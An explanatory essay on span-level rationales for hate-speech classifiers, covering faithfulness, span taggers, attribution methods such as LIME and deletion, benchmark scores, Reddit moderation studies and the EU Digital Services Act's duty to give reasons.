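# Highlighting the hateful words: span-level rationales for flagged users and for rewording before posting

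## What is a span-level rationale, and what is it meant to do?

A span-level rationale is the set of words in a post that a person or a program gives as the reason for calling the post hateful. The United Nations defines hate speech as pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of who they are. People write far more posts than moderators can read, so platforms search for hate speech with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new text into categories. When a classifier flags a post as hateful, the platform may warn the author, send the post to a moderator for review, or remove it.

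Take an invented post: "People from [group] are vermin and should leave." A system could return any of these for it:

| Output | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
| Label | Hateful |
| Score | 0.94 |
| Highlight | People from [group] are **vermin** and **should leave** |

The label gives the classifier's verdict without explaining it. The score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, is the classifier's confidence in that verdict. The highlight marks two spans, where a span is one or more consecutive words. Together, these spans are the rationale, which is called a highlight when it appears on a reader's screen.

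Moderation services usually return labels and scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of thirteen categories of harmful content, and a score for each category. Its "hate" category covers hatred based on race, religion, disability and several other characteristics, while hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. A developer who submitted the invented post would learn how high it scored for hate, but not which words affected the score. Perspective API, a similar service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 241 research papers on or using it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after 31 December 2026.

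A highlight can be good in two separate ways. Plausibility is how closely it matches the words people would mark. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier relied on. If the classifier flagged the invented post mainly because it mentions [group], the highlight in the table would be highly plausible but wrong about why the post was flagged. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two properties or never state which one they are measuring.

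### The argument for marking words

Masud, Khan and colleagues (2023) make the fullest short case for span-level rationales in *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2023*. They organised HateNorm, a competition in which twelve teams built programs to find hateful spans in English tweets (the best entry scored 0.58 out of 1). They argue that flags from black-box models, whose workings nobody can readily inspect, "can perplex users" about why a post was flagged. They add that a platform can also suggest a rewording before a post goes public, and that both explaining a flag and suggesting a rewording depend on knowing which words are hateful.

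They add that spans can serve as "a tool for post hoc analysis". They do not explain the phrase, but it probably means going back over flagged posts to see what was in them, and they do hope the competing systems will assist moderators.

In the first part of the argument, Masud and colleagues assert that an unexplained flag is baffling, but they surveyed no flagged users, ran no experiment on them and cite nobody who did. The claim may well be true, though someone who typed a slur could easily know why the post was flagged.

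*HateRephrase* (Agarwal, Chen and Sastry, 2023) is a more direct challenge to the claim that rewording depends on spans. It asked general-purpose language models for milder versions of hateful posts, without using a separate program to find the spans first. Its two annotators preferred the rewordings from one of those models, GPT-3.5, to the ones people had written. The instructions told the models to change only the hateful spans, so the models still had to locate the offending words in some way, but they didn't have to list them. Software can therefore rewrite a post without a highlight, though a highlight is more useful to people rewriting their own posts.

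An older version of the argument was about helping moderators. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) proposed highlighting the words that "made the system classify the posts as toxic", so that moderators could quickly find the objectionable part of a long comment and approve or reject the system's decision. The competition's web page, *Task description*, adds that moderators prefer highlighted words to an unexplained score.

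The data behind the competition don't match that aim. To produce the correct answers, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowd workers comments that other people had already judged toxic and asked which parts were responsible. No system's decisions were involved, so a team could have matched the workers' answers perfectly without knowing why any classifier flagged a comment.

### Highlights that look the same

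The meaning of a highlight depends on where it came from, even though highlights from different sources can look the same on a screen. There are three main possible sources.

A person may have marked the rationale. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and for the first two labels they also highlighted the words that could justify their choice. They highlighted between five and six words per post on average, and a typical post had about 23 words. These highlights record what a human reader found hateful. However, some of them are one person's account of another person's judgement, because the researchers could not always get the annotator who had labelled a post to highlight it too.

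The highlighted span may come from a span tagger, a model trained on human markings to label each word of a new post as inside or outside a hateful span. *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization* (Masud, Bedi and colleagues, 2022) describes NACL, a system that uses a span tagger to help tone down hateful posts. After an existing classifier flags a post, NACL estimates the intensity of its hatred on a scale from 1 to 10. If the estimate is above 5, the span tagger marks the hateful words and another component paraphrases them. The tagger learned from posts in which annotators had marked slurs and abusive terms, calls for violence, negative stereotypes based on unfounded claims, and hashtags supporting any of these. It would quite likely pick out "vermin" in the invented post.

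The span tagger has no access to the classifier that raised the flag. If the platform switched to another classifier that flagged the same post for a different reason, NACL would produce the same highlight. Its spans predict what annotators would have marked, so they cannot explain the flag, even if they predict it very well.

The highlighted words may instead come from an attribution method, which estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's output. The crudest method is to delete a word and run the classifier again. Suppose the invented post scores 0.94 as written, 0.90 without "vermin" and 0.40 without "[group]". Only deleting the group's name changes the outcome, so an accurate highlight would colour "[group]". Of these sources, only attribution is meant to explain why the classifier flagged the post. But its scores are estimates, and different methods can give different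 results for the same classifier, so the explanation needs testing.

Human marks and attributions do differ in practice. Mathew and colleagues print one hateful post with the annotators' marks and, below it, the words that an attribution method called LIME picked out for each of six classifiers. These words vary between classifiers, even among those that labelled the post correctly. The classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, relied on several of the words that the annotators had marked but wrongly labelled the post offensive rather than hateful.

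Some systems blur these categories. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) use attention supervision to train a classifier so that its attention weights (the internal numbers that govern how much it draws on each word) match the words people marked. They then present the words with the highest weights as the model's own rationale. These highlights will resemble human marks because the classifier was trained to match them, but the resemblance doesn't show whether the classifier's verdict depends on those words.

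A chatbot can also produce a highlight if someone asks it to list the hateful words. *X-MuTeST* (2026) gives a Hindi example in which language models found the explicit insult "dog" but missed two other expressions that a human annotator had marked, one of them the word for barking. If a different system flagged the text, the chatbot's list is no more reliable an explanation of the flag than a span tagger's output. Even if the chatbot flagged the text itself, its list may not show why. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point about written explanations from a model trained on human ones, because the training makes the explanations convincing but does nothing to make them accurate.

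In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against calling a model's highlights "rationales", partly because researchers use the term for several different things and partly because it suggests a human-like intention behind the choice of which words to highlight.

### What each use requires

A highlight meant to explain a flag must be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg list dispute as one use of highlights. A person can object that the marked words do not justify the decision, or that the model ignored words that are unmarked. Both objections assume that the highlight is faithful. If the platform highlights "vermin" when the group's name was the main reason for the flag, an author who appeals will be disputing a reason that played little part in the decision. An author who deletes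 "vermin" instead may find the new version flagged as well.

They illustrate this with an imaginary review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was only disappointed that it was so short. One component of the system selects words from the review, and a second uses only those words to classify the review as positive or negative. The first component was trained to imitate human highlights, but in its training data "Iran" was a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed". It therefore reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", the sort of word people highlight. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the verdict positive. The reader sees "disappointed" as a respectable reason for a decision that was actually based on "Iran". The same could happen with hate speech, with the group's name in place of "Iran" and the insult in place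 of "disappointed".

A reader cannot detect the substitution by examining the explanation more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg write in the earlier paper that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons shown beside it.

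Auditing, the search for systematic faults in a classifier, needs faithfulness for the same reason. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT classifier on posts from Gab and used attribution to see which words it weighted most. Group names, such as "muslim" and "mexican", ranked very high. They then ran the classifier on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained such words and were assumed to be free of hate speech. It wrongly flagged about 22 percent of them. When they retrained it to put less weight on the names, the best version flagged about 10 percent. A span tagger would not have helped find this fault, because a sober news report contains no insults to mark and no annotator would consider the group names hateful.

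Even a faithful highlight explains only part of a decision. *xList-Hate* (2026) argues that word-level attributions reveal correlations and leave out any reasoning from a definition of hate speech. If the highlight is faithful, an author who sees "vermin" in red can trust that the classifier reacted to that word, but still needs to be told that the platform forbids comparing people to animals.

Making a post less hurtful is a different task, and what the classifier relied on hardly matters for it. The post's author needs to know which words will hurt its readers. Human marks, or a span tagger that imitates them well, are the right tool if the annotators fairly represent those readers, which isn't guaranteed. In the data behind NACL, two annotators marked every post and a third broke ties.

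*HCDIR* (Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), a system for rewording comments in Indian languages, uses its own classifier's attributions instead of human marks to choose which words to change. It takes the words with the highest attributions, blanks out half of them and has a language model fill the gaps with something milder. This works if the classifier gives high attributions to the same words that people would mark. With a classifier like the one Kennedy and colleagues examined, the method could replace the name of the group and leave the insult in place.

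Some authors don't want to be kinder and only want to get their posts past the filter. A faithful highlight shows them which words the filter reacts to. With the made-up numbers above, misspelling [group] might be enough to escape the flag, and the post would be just as nasty to readers. So the highlight that is most useful for an honest appeal is also the most useful for evasion. A plausible highlight helps evaders less, but it may mislead everyone else.

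The same ambiguity affects how researchers measure success. In one test of NACL, Masud and colleagues checked whether rewording posts lowered the confidence of three hate-speech classifiers. Lower confidence could mean that a post had become milder, or only that it had become harder to detect. They also asked people to rate the remaining hatred, and only such ratings can distinguish the two.

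## Do flagged users know why they were flagged, and does an explanation help?

Many people whose posts are removed don't know why, and those who receive a reason tend to view the decision more favorably. Both findings come mostly from Reddit, a site divided into communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set the rules and remove posts that break them. Little of this research is about hate speech, but it comes closest to testing Masud and colleagues' claim that unexplained flags confuse people.

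### What people say after a removal

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users about a post of theirs that moderators had just removed. A script picked subreddits at random and noted the newest post in each if it was less than 12 hours old. Three hours later, it messaged the users whose posts had been removed. After a week, about 8 percent of the people contacted had completed the survey. Four in five respondents were men, and more than half were aged 18 to 24.

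The researchers invited people to explain how they felt and sorted the 849 written answers by theme. They found that 37 percent did not understand the removal and 29 percent were frustrated by it. Because they did not ask about either reaction directly, a confused person who wrote only about being angry would not count towards the 37 percent, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower if people with a grievance were more likely to answer.

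Some of the confusion arose because Reddit did not automatically tell authors about a removal, and 42 percent of the respondents had not noticed theirs until they received the survey invitation. A one-line notice would have helped them, even if it didn't highlight any words.

Other respondents knew what they had done. One called his own post "disgusting" and had hoped for some funny reactions before moderators removed it. Another, who complained that Reddit forbids criticism of Jews, had a theory about what moderators object to and disputed the rule itself. Highlighting words would not settle that dispute. If people who post hate speech are more often like these two than like the average Reddit user, the 37 percent overstates their confusion. The survey doesn't report their answers separately, so we can't check whether this is so.

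The survey's best support for highlights is in its detailed analysis. Among people who had noticed that the subreddit had rules, those who said they had read them before posting were less likely to call the removal fair. This contradicts the survey's abstract, which associates reading a community's guidelines with seeing the removal as fair. Several of those who had read the rules were sure they had complied. One wrote, "I read the rules and my submission was within the guidelines," and so had no idea what had gone wrong. Sending this person back to the rules would achieve little. They need to know what in the post broke the rules, which highlighted words could show.

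On other platforms, some users could not tell which post had led to a sanction. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, read 380 reports that users had sent to an advocacy website between 2015 and 2017, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. In 108 of them, the user was unsure what content had triggered the sanction. Only half of the users were confident that they understood the platform's action. These people chose to complain, so the proportions don't describe users in general, but the individual cases show how little information a notice could contain. Facebook suspended an Australian page with many contributors and told its owner only that a post contained "malicious or misleading content". The owner had to guess whether this meant a post about authoritarianism in American politics or one about a Chinese power grid.

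Suzor and colleagues recommend that notices identify the content, the rule it broke, and the people or automated processes behind the decision. They suggest including a link to the content or an extract from it. An extract from a long post can show the user which passage broke the rule, much as a highlight would, but an extract from a one-sentence post only repeats what the user wrote.

### Explanations and perceived fairness

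About 40 percent of the people in Jhaver and colleagues' survey said that moderators had explained why their post was removed. They were more likely than the others to think the removal fair, and this association was fairly strong (standardised coefficient 0.384, where zero means no association). They were only slightly more likely to say that they would post in the subreddit again (0.088), and this result reflects what people said they would do a few hours after losing a post.

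The analysis adjusted for age, education, gender and history on Reddit, but not for what the person had posted or whether they already knew about the removal. The second omission matters because an explanation also tells the person about the removal. In a separate analysis, people who had noticed the removal before the survey were more likely to think it fair, so some of the apparent benefit of explanations may come from just learning about the removal.

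Among people who had received an explanation, 64 percent said it told them something new, and this group was more inclined to see the removal as fair. It made no significant difference whether they thought a person or a bot had sent the explanation, or whether it came as a public comment, a private message or a short tag on the post. The result for bots is mildly encouraging for highlights, which software would have to produce. The researchers suspect that the human explanations were no better because moderators often paste in prepared text, so both kinds read as generic.

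Automation would also save moderators some work. In *Cleaning Up the Community*, a Georgia Tech article about this research, Jhaver notes that Reddit's moderators are volunteers and asks whether it is fair to expect them to provide explanations too.

### What people do next

In a companion study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) looked at behaviour instead of opinions, analysing 32 million Reddit posts. They used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and found that moderators' explanations often taught users the community's norms. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

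In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion on the site of the forum-software company Discourse, people who run forums drew a practical lesson from the paper. One participant argued for giving authors reasons they could use to fix their posts. Another thought the category "inappropriate" needed more structure, because a user given that reason would simply protest that the post was fine. A user whose post is flagged as "hateful" could object in the same way.

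The 32 million posts are hard to interpret because nobody assigned the explanations at random. Moderators who explain removals may run friendlier communities. They may also explain honest mistakes but silently delete abuse. In either case, the users who received explanations would probably have behaved better afterwards than other users even without them. Researchers can adjust for differences that Reddit records, such as how often someone posts, but Reddit does not record whether a person meant well. A larger sample makes the association more precise but does not remove this bias.

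*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) studied people who saw someone else's post removed with an explanation. It paired users who had commented in a discussion containing such an explanation, on either of two large subreddits, with users who had similar histories but had not. The bystanders went on to post more than their counterparts, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. Jhaver and colleagues describe this method as stronger than plain correlation but short of proof. Commenting is an imperfect sign of having read the explanation, and people who join such discussions may already be getting more active.

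Shan and Qiu (2026), in *Balancing Acts*, followed about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. They compared how users changed after having a post removed with how others changed over the same period. This cancels out fixed differences between people, such as one being habitually ruder than another. According to Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, an article for the University of Florida, removal was followed by fewer rule violations and more upvotes, Reddit's votes of approval. Both effects were stronger when users received explanations or guidelines. Alsup gives no figures for the size of these effects, so it is hard to say whether they would matter much to a platform.

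The evidence on explanations is also weaker than the evidence on removals, because moderators still chose who received an explanation. Upvotes measure popularity, so a hateful post could collect plenty of them in a subreddit whose members despise [group]. Shan and Qiu found that users also learned from watching other people's removals, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that bystanders posted more but not better.

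The most recent dataset is less encouraging about serious violations. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) traced 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from January 2021 to December 2025. They found the events by searching for moderators' explanations, so every user in the data had received one. The study can therefore compare different explanations and different senders, but it can't compare explaining with saying nothing.

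For each event, the researchers estimated how likely it was that the user had withdrawn, meaning that their posting fell steeply, or resisted, meaning that moderators acted against them again at an unusually high rate. They counted the absence of both as compliance. The table shows how much messages from bots differed from messages sent by people, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Bot messages compared with | Difference in compliance | Difference in withdrawal |
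|---|---|---|
| Shared accounts of a moderator team | +0.078 | −0.085 |
| Moderators' personal accounts | +0.045 | −0.072 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message feels impersonal and therefore less like a judgement. That may be right, though bots also tend to handle the clear-cut cases. The differences are modest, but they again suggest that people don't object to an explanation because it is automated.

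This definition of compliance is broad enough to include someone who learns to misspell a slur so that the filter misses it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the norms or found a way round them.

Little of the data concerns hate speech. About half of the events involved problems such as an account being too new or having too few points. Only about 1 percent involved "harmful or illegal content", a category that includes malicious posts, copyright violations and sexual material. Hate speech has no category of its own. Compliance averaged 0.765 for harmful or illegal content, compared with 0.878 for formatting errors. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance in every category, but the association was nearly five times as steep for harmful or illegal content as for account problems.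 Zhou and colleagues conclude that platforms should not expect well-designed messages to reform people who post harmful material.

Another possible explanation is that moderators write the longest messages to the users who have caused them the most trouble.

That would produce the same pattern even if the messages provoked nobody, and Zhou and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causes. The results also varied with the kind of detail, since messages with more causal reasoning were associated with less resistance overall. A highlight adds detail without adding length, so it isn't clear which of these results would apply to it.

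### Trust, and when it is misplaced

Experiments avoid the problem of who gets an explanation, because the researchers decide that by lot. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, randomly divided 676 people among 18 versions of a system that classified posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. The versions differed in three respects:

- who made the decision: an AI, a human, or both together
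- how open the system was: no transparency, transparency only, or "interactive transparency"
- what the decision was: flagged or not flagged

The study had 18 versions, with about 38 people in each. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* describes the interactive version, in which participants saw a list of words the AI had selected for classifying posts and could add their own. Those with transparency only presumably saw the list but couldn't change it, though Penn State also describes transparency more loosely, as signalling that a machine is involved.

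Overall, people trusted the AI about as much as human moderators. They trusted it more when they thought of machines as accurate and objective, and less when they thought of machines as unable to make subjective judgements. Being able to give feedback raised trust because it gave people a greater sense of control. The abstract reports no similar gain from transparency alone, so being able to give feedback may matter more than seeing the highlighted words.

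Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing highlights, but a list of words that a system uses in general doesn't show which words decided a particular case. "Vermin" could be on the list without having influenced the flag. The participants were also not defending their own posts. The reported gains are in trust, not understanding, and Molina told Penn State that helping people understand AI, as well as trust it, was a question for future work.

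More trust is an improvement only if the classifier deserves it. Suppose a classifier that reacts to the names of groups, like the one Kennedy and colleagues examined, flags a sober post about violence against one of those groups. If a convincing explanation persuades the author to accept the decision, the author loses a legitimate post and doesn't file an appeal that might have revealed the fault to the platform.

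Molina and Sundar want to promote "appropriate reliance", which should mean trusting the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, but the three things they varied did not include the accuracy of the decision. Jhaver and colleagues' survey of Reddit users also did not check whether the moderators had been right, so a higher fairness rating could mean that people accepted a good decision or put up with a bad one. Either would mean fewer complaints for the platform. Suzor and colleagues warn that an organisation can use transparency as theatre, to fend off demands for real accountability.

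A better measure would be whether explanations lead people to contest incorrect flags and accept correct ones. By that measure, an explanation that lowers trust in a bad classifier would count as a success.

### The legal duty to give reasons

In the European Union, giving reasons is a legal duty whatever its effect on trust. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, applies when a service removes a user's content, makes it less visible or suspends the account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service must send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

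- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision
- the law or contractual term at issue, and why the content falls foul of it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The information must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and must allow the user to use the routes of appeal effectively. The article does not mention marking words. For the invented post about [group], a sentence explaining that the platform forbids comparing people to vermin would probably be enough. If a post runs to several thousand words, the platform arguably has to identify the passage to be precise enough.

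A highlight alone could not satisfy Article 17, since it doesn't include the rule applied or a way to appeal. An unfaithful highlight could make a statement of reasons worse by misdescribing the facts behind the decision. A warning that leaves the post up and fully visible probably falls outside Article 17, because it restricts nothing. The duty therefore matters most when a platform removes a post or reduces its visibility, and least when it uses highlights to encourage rewording before posting.

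Both courts and regulators can enforce the duty. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that X had breached it by limiting the visibility of a user's account without giving him an adequate statement of reasons. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for failings in its verification badges, advertising archive and data access for researchers, not for breaching this duty. Neither outcome depended on whether a platform must point to particular words.

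### Would highlighted words do better?

A moderator can set up a Reddit bot to remove posts that match a known pattern and send a prepared explanation. If the bot removes a post because the account is too new, the explanation can include that rule, which is the actual reason for the removal, and the user knows to wait. A hate-speech classifier trained on examples has no such rule to quote. Its highlight is an estimate of why it flagged the post, so the success of simple bots is weak evidence that highlights would help people.

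Much less is known about how people understand decisions by classifiers. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had censored, makes this point about algorithmic moderation in general. Its main figures on confusion come from the same 2019 survey of Reddit users, so much of the argument depends on one survey.

Developers have meanwhile kept building systems that explain flags. *Explain the Flag* (2026) criticizes automated systems for often flagging or removing hate speech without telling users why. It presents a system that uses a language model to combine the output of two separate processes into a written explanation of the flag. Unlike highlighted words, a written explanation can describe context and name a rule.

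The most relevant recent comparison of highlighted words and written explanations is *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which asked people about both as explanations for an AI's judgement that a product review was fake. Participants often took an explanation to describe both the features of the review and the features that the AI had considered. If flagged users read highlights in the same way, they will assume that the marked words are the classifier's reasons, even when a separate span tagger chose them. The platform would then have to tell users that the highlights don't show the classifier's reasons.

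Participants also wanted more selective highlighting, less visual clutter, and notes on why particular words mattered. Several suggested combining the highlighting with a written explanation.

These people were assessing reviews, though, and had no post of their own at stake. There seems to be no study of authors who see highlights on their own flagged posts, apart from work on drafting tools such as RECAST, which shows people the words in a comment that affect a toxicity classifier's score. A platform could run such a study by giving some authors only a notice, others the rule, and others the rule with a highlight. It could then ask them to predict which edits would clear the flag, and check their predictions by running the classifier on those edits.

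## How does a system find the hateful words?

Span taggers, attribution methods and general-purpose language models differ in how they choose the words to highlight.

### Labelling each word

A span tagger gives every word in a post one of three labels. B marks the beginning of a hateful span, I marks a word that continues one, and O marks a word outside any span. For the invented post, the correct labels are:

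| People | from | [group] | are | vermin | and | should | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | O | B | O | B | I |

"Vermin" is a one-word span, so no I label follows it. Because B and I are separate labels, the tagger can tell two adjacent spans apart.

Most current taggers start with a language model such as BERT, which turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. So "vermin" gets different numbers in a hateful post than in an advertisement for pest control. Another layer, trained on posts that people have marked, turns each word's numbers into a score for each label.

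The simplest tagger then picks the highest-scoring label for each word separately, which can produce nonsense. Suppose it scores "should" at 1.2 for O and 1.0 for B, and "leave" at 2.0 for I and 0.8 for O. Picking separately gives O and then I, a span that continues without having begun. A conditional random field (CRF) is an extra layer that also scores each pair of neighbouring labels, using values it learned from the training data. I never follows O in that data, so the pair might score −10, while B followed by I might score 1 and O followed by O might score 0.5. The leading candidates then add up as follows:

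- O, I: 1.2 + 2.0 − 10 = −6.8
- O, O: 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.5
- B, I: 1.0 + 2.0 + 1 = 4.0

The CRF picks the label sequence with the highest total score, so it marks "should leave" as one span, even though O scored higher for "should" alone.

### How well taggers do

HateNorm, a 2023 competition organised by Masud and colleagues, used 3,027 English tweets. The teams trained their programs on 2,421 of them. The organisers used another 182 to give feedback during the month-long contest and the remaining 424 to rank the teams.

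HateNorm counted a span as correct only if it began and ended exactly where the human marking did. Precision is the share of the program's spans that are correct, and recall is the share of the human spans that the program found. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. The official measure was macro-F1, which averages F1 over types of span, but HateNorm had only one type, so this was the same as F1.

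The winning system scored 0.58, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.51 and the roughly 0.35 scored by the organisers' basic starter program. It combined several taggers built on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT that was trained to fill in missing runs of words. The winners did not improve on the organisers' own SpanBERT system, which was published the year before and had also scored 0.58.

The winning system and the organisers' system both used a CRF, but the results are weak evidence that the CRF improved their performance. The competition report doesn't compare the same tagger with and without the CRF layer, and half the teams didn't use one. The runner-up even dropped the I label and used only B and O. One-word spans were the most common kind in the training data, and a CRF helps less when there is no second word to attach.

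Every tweet in HateNorm contained at least one hateful span, so the taggers did not have to classify posts as hateful or not. A platform would need a classifier to do that first, as in NACL, because a tagger trained only on hateful posts may well mark words in a harmless one.

Masud and colleagues don't break the errors down by type, but a tagger can go wrong on the invented post in several ways. The table scores four imperfect highlights by HateNorm's exact-span rule and by the more lenient rule of SemEval-2021, the earlier competition on toxic comments, which counts matching characters:

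| Highlighted spans | Mistake | Exact-span F1 | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vermin", "leave" | One span too short | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| "are vermin", "should leave" | One span too long | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "vermin and should leave" | Two spans run together | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| "People", "vermin", "should leave" | Harmless word marked | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Most readers would find the third highlight usable, yet it scores zero under HateNorm's rule, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean that four highlights in ten are useless. The exact-span rule also gives the fourth highlight a higher score than the second, although marking "People" as hateful is surely a worse mistake than including "are".

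Real taggers also miss hateful words entirely. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, looked at the mistakes of a SpanBERT tagger trained on toxic comments. It marked nothing in one comment that contained a crude sexual insult. It marked words in another comment that quoted "people are dumb" only to doubt that this was the best description. In a third comment, about a "cabal of losers", it marked words where the annotators had marked none, though many readers would consider those words toxic.

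### The SemEval-2021 scores

The best of the 91 teams that Pavlopoulos and colleagues scored in SemEval-2021 reached 70.83 out of 100. This higher score is not directly comparable with HateNorm's 0.58 because the rules and the material differ. "Toxic" in SemEval covers any rude or disrespectful comment, and most of the toxic spans in the training data were single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most frequent.

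A simple word list scored 64.98, less than six points behind the winning system, which combined three BERT-based taggers by majority vote. The list contained words that often appeared inside toxic spans in the training data and rarely outside them, and the program marked those words wherever they occurred. Random marking scored 12.22.

SemEval-2021 also included comments in which the annotators had not agreed on any toxic span. A program earned full marks on such a comment for marking nothing and zero for marking anything. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the averages hard to interpret. The 2022 paper used the same rule on about 11,000 toxic comments, about 5,000 of which had no agreed span, so a program that never marked a word would have scored about 45. The best system in that paper, the SpanBERT tagger, scored 63.0.

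### Working backwards from a classifier

Attribution methods need no human markings, only a classifier and the post it scored, and they calculate each word's score in different ways.

Attention weights are the easiest to obtain, because a classifier like BERT computes them anyway. BERT processes a post in layers, and each layer updates the numbers for every word by mixing in numbers from the other words. The attention weights are the proportions of each mix, so they add up to 1. Each layer has several sets of weights, so Pavlopoulos and colleagues averaged the sets in BERT's last layer to get one figure per word. For the invented post, the result might be 0.40 for "[group]", 0.25 for "vermin", 0.12 for "leave" and very little for the rest. These figures show how BERT mixed information from the words, which may differ from what determined its classification.

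Gradients measure how sensitive the hate score is to each word. The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. The method combines the rates for each word into one figure, often after multiplying each rate by the number it belongs to. If a slight change to "[group]" would move the score more than a slight change to "vermin", "[group]" gets the higher attribution. A single calculation covers every word, so the method is fast. However, the effect of a slight change can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the word. When a classifier is almost certain, its score may barely respond to small changes, so even a decisive word can have a gradient near zero. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradients at many points between a blank input and the real post.

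Deletion directly measures how removing a word changes the classifier's score. With the made-up scores from earlier, the attributions are 0.04 for "vermin" and 0.54 for "[group]". The method runs the classifier once more for every word. It also produces broken sentences such as "People from are vermin", which the classifier may score oddly just for being ungrammatical. Finally, it underrates redundant words. If a post contains two slurs and either is enough for a flag, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both get attributions near zero.

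LIME, the method that Mathew and colleagues applied to their classifiers, deals with this last problem by removing several words at once. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the post, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the scores.
3. Fit a simple model to the scores, in which each word adds a fixed amount whenever it is present. Copies closer to the original count for more.
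4. Use those fixed amounts as the attributions.

A real run may use thousands of copies, but four are enough to show the idea if only "[group]" and "vermin" vary and all the copies count equally:

| "[group]" | "vermin" | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.94 |
| Present | Removed | 0.90 |
| Removed | Present | 0.40 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.10 |

The average score is 0.92 with "[group]" and 0.25 without it, so the best-fitting model gives the name a weight of 0.67. The averages with and without "vermin" are 0.67 and 0.50, which gives that word 0.17. Deletion gave "vermin" only 0.04, because the group's name kept the score high without it. LIME also tries copies that lack the name, where removing "vermin" lowers the score more. Because LIME picks the copies at random, two runs on the same post can give slightly different attributions.

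### From scores to a highlight

None of these methods produces a highlight by itself. Someone still has to decide which scores are high enough to colour a word.

One option is to highlight every word whose score passes a threshold. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that all the SemEval-2021 teams that relied on attributions, including LIME, deletion and attention, did this. With a threshold of 0.2, the attention weights above would highlight "[group]" and "vermin". A threshold on deletion scores can also leave a post unmarked if no word has much effect. The result depends heavily on the threshold, though, and lowering it to 0.1 would also highlight "leave".

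Another option is to colour a fixed number of words, such as the five with the highest attributions. Five is roughly the length of the average human marking in HateXplain, and a fixed number makes it easy to compare methods fairly. But it misleads readers, because it always marks something. In the eight-word invented post, it would colour at least two words besides "vermin", "should" and "leave", even if those two had contributed nothing. It would also colour five words in "Happy birthday to my very kind neighbour". A reader can't tell from the colour whether a word mattered or only scored higher than the rest.

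The 2022 paper compared highlights from attention and from taggers on the same comments. The taggers learned from human markings, while the attention highlights came from classifiers that had learned only which comments were toxic. The researchers tuned the threshold for the attention highlights on separate comments. The BiLSTM in the table is an older kind of network that reads text in both directions.

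| Method | Character F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| SpanBERT tagger | 63.0 |
| BERT tagger | 59.7 |
| BiLSTM tagger | 58.9 |
| BiLSTM classifier's attention | 57.7 |
| BERT classifier's attention | 49.1 |
| List of words from training spans | 41.0 |

The BiLSTM classifier's attention came within about a point of the BiLSTM tagger's score. This is useful because labels for whole posts are much easier to collect than marked words. Adding 80,000 comments labelled only as toxic or not raised the attention score to 58.8.

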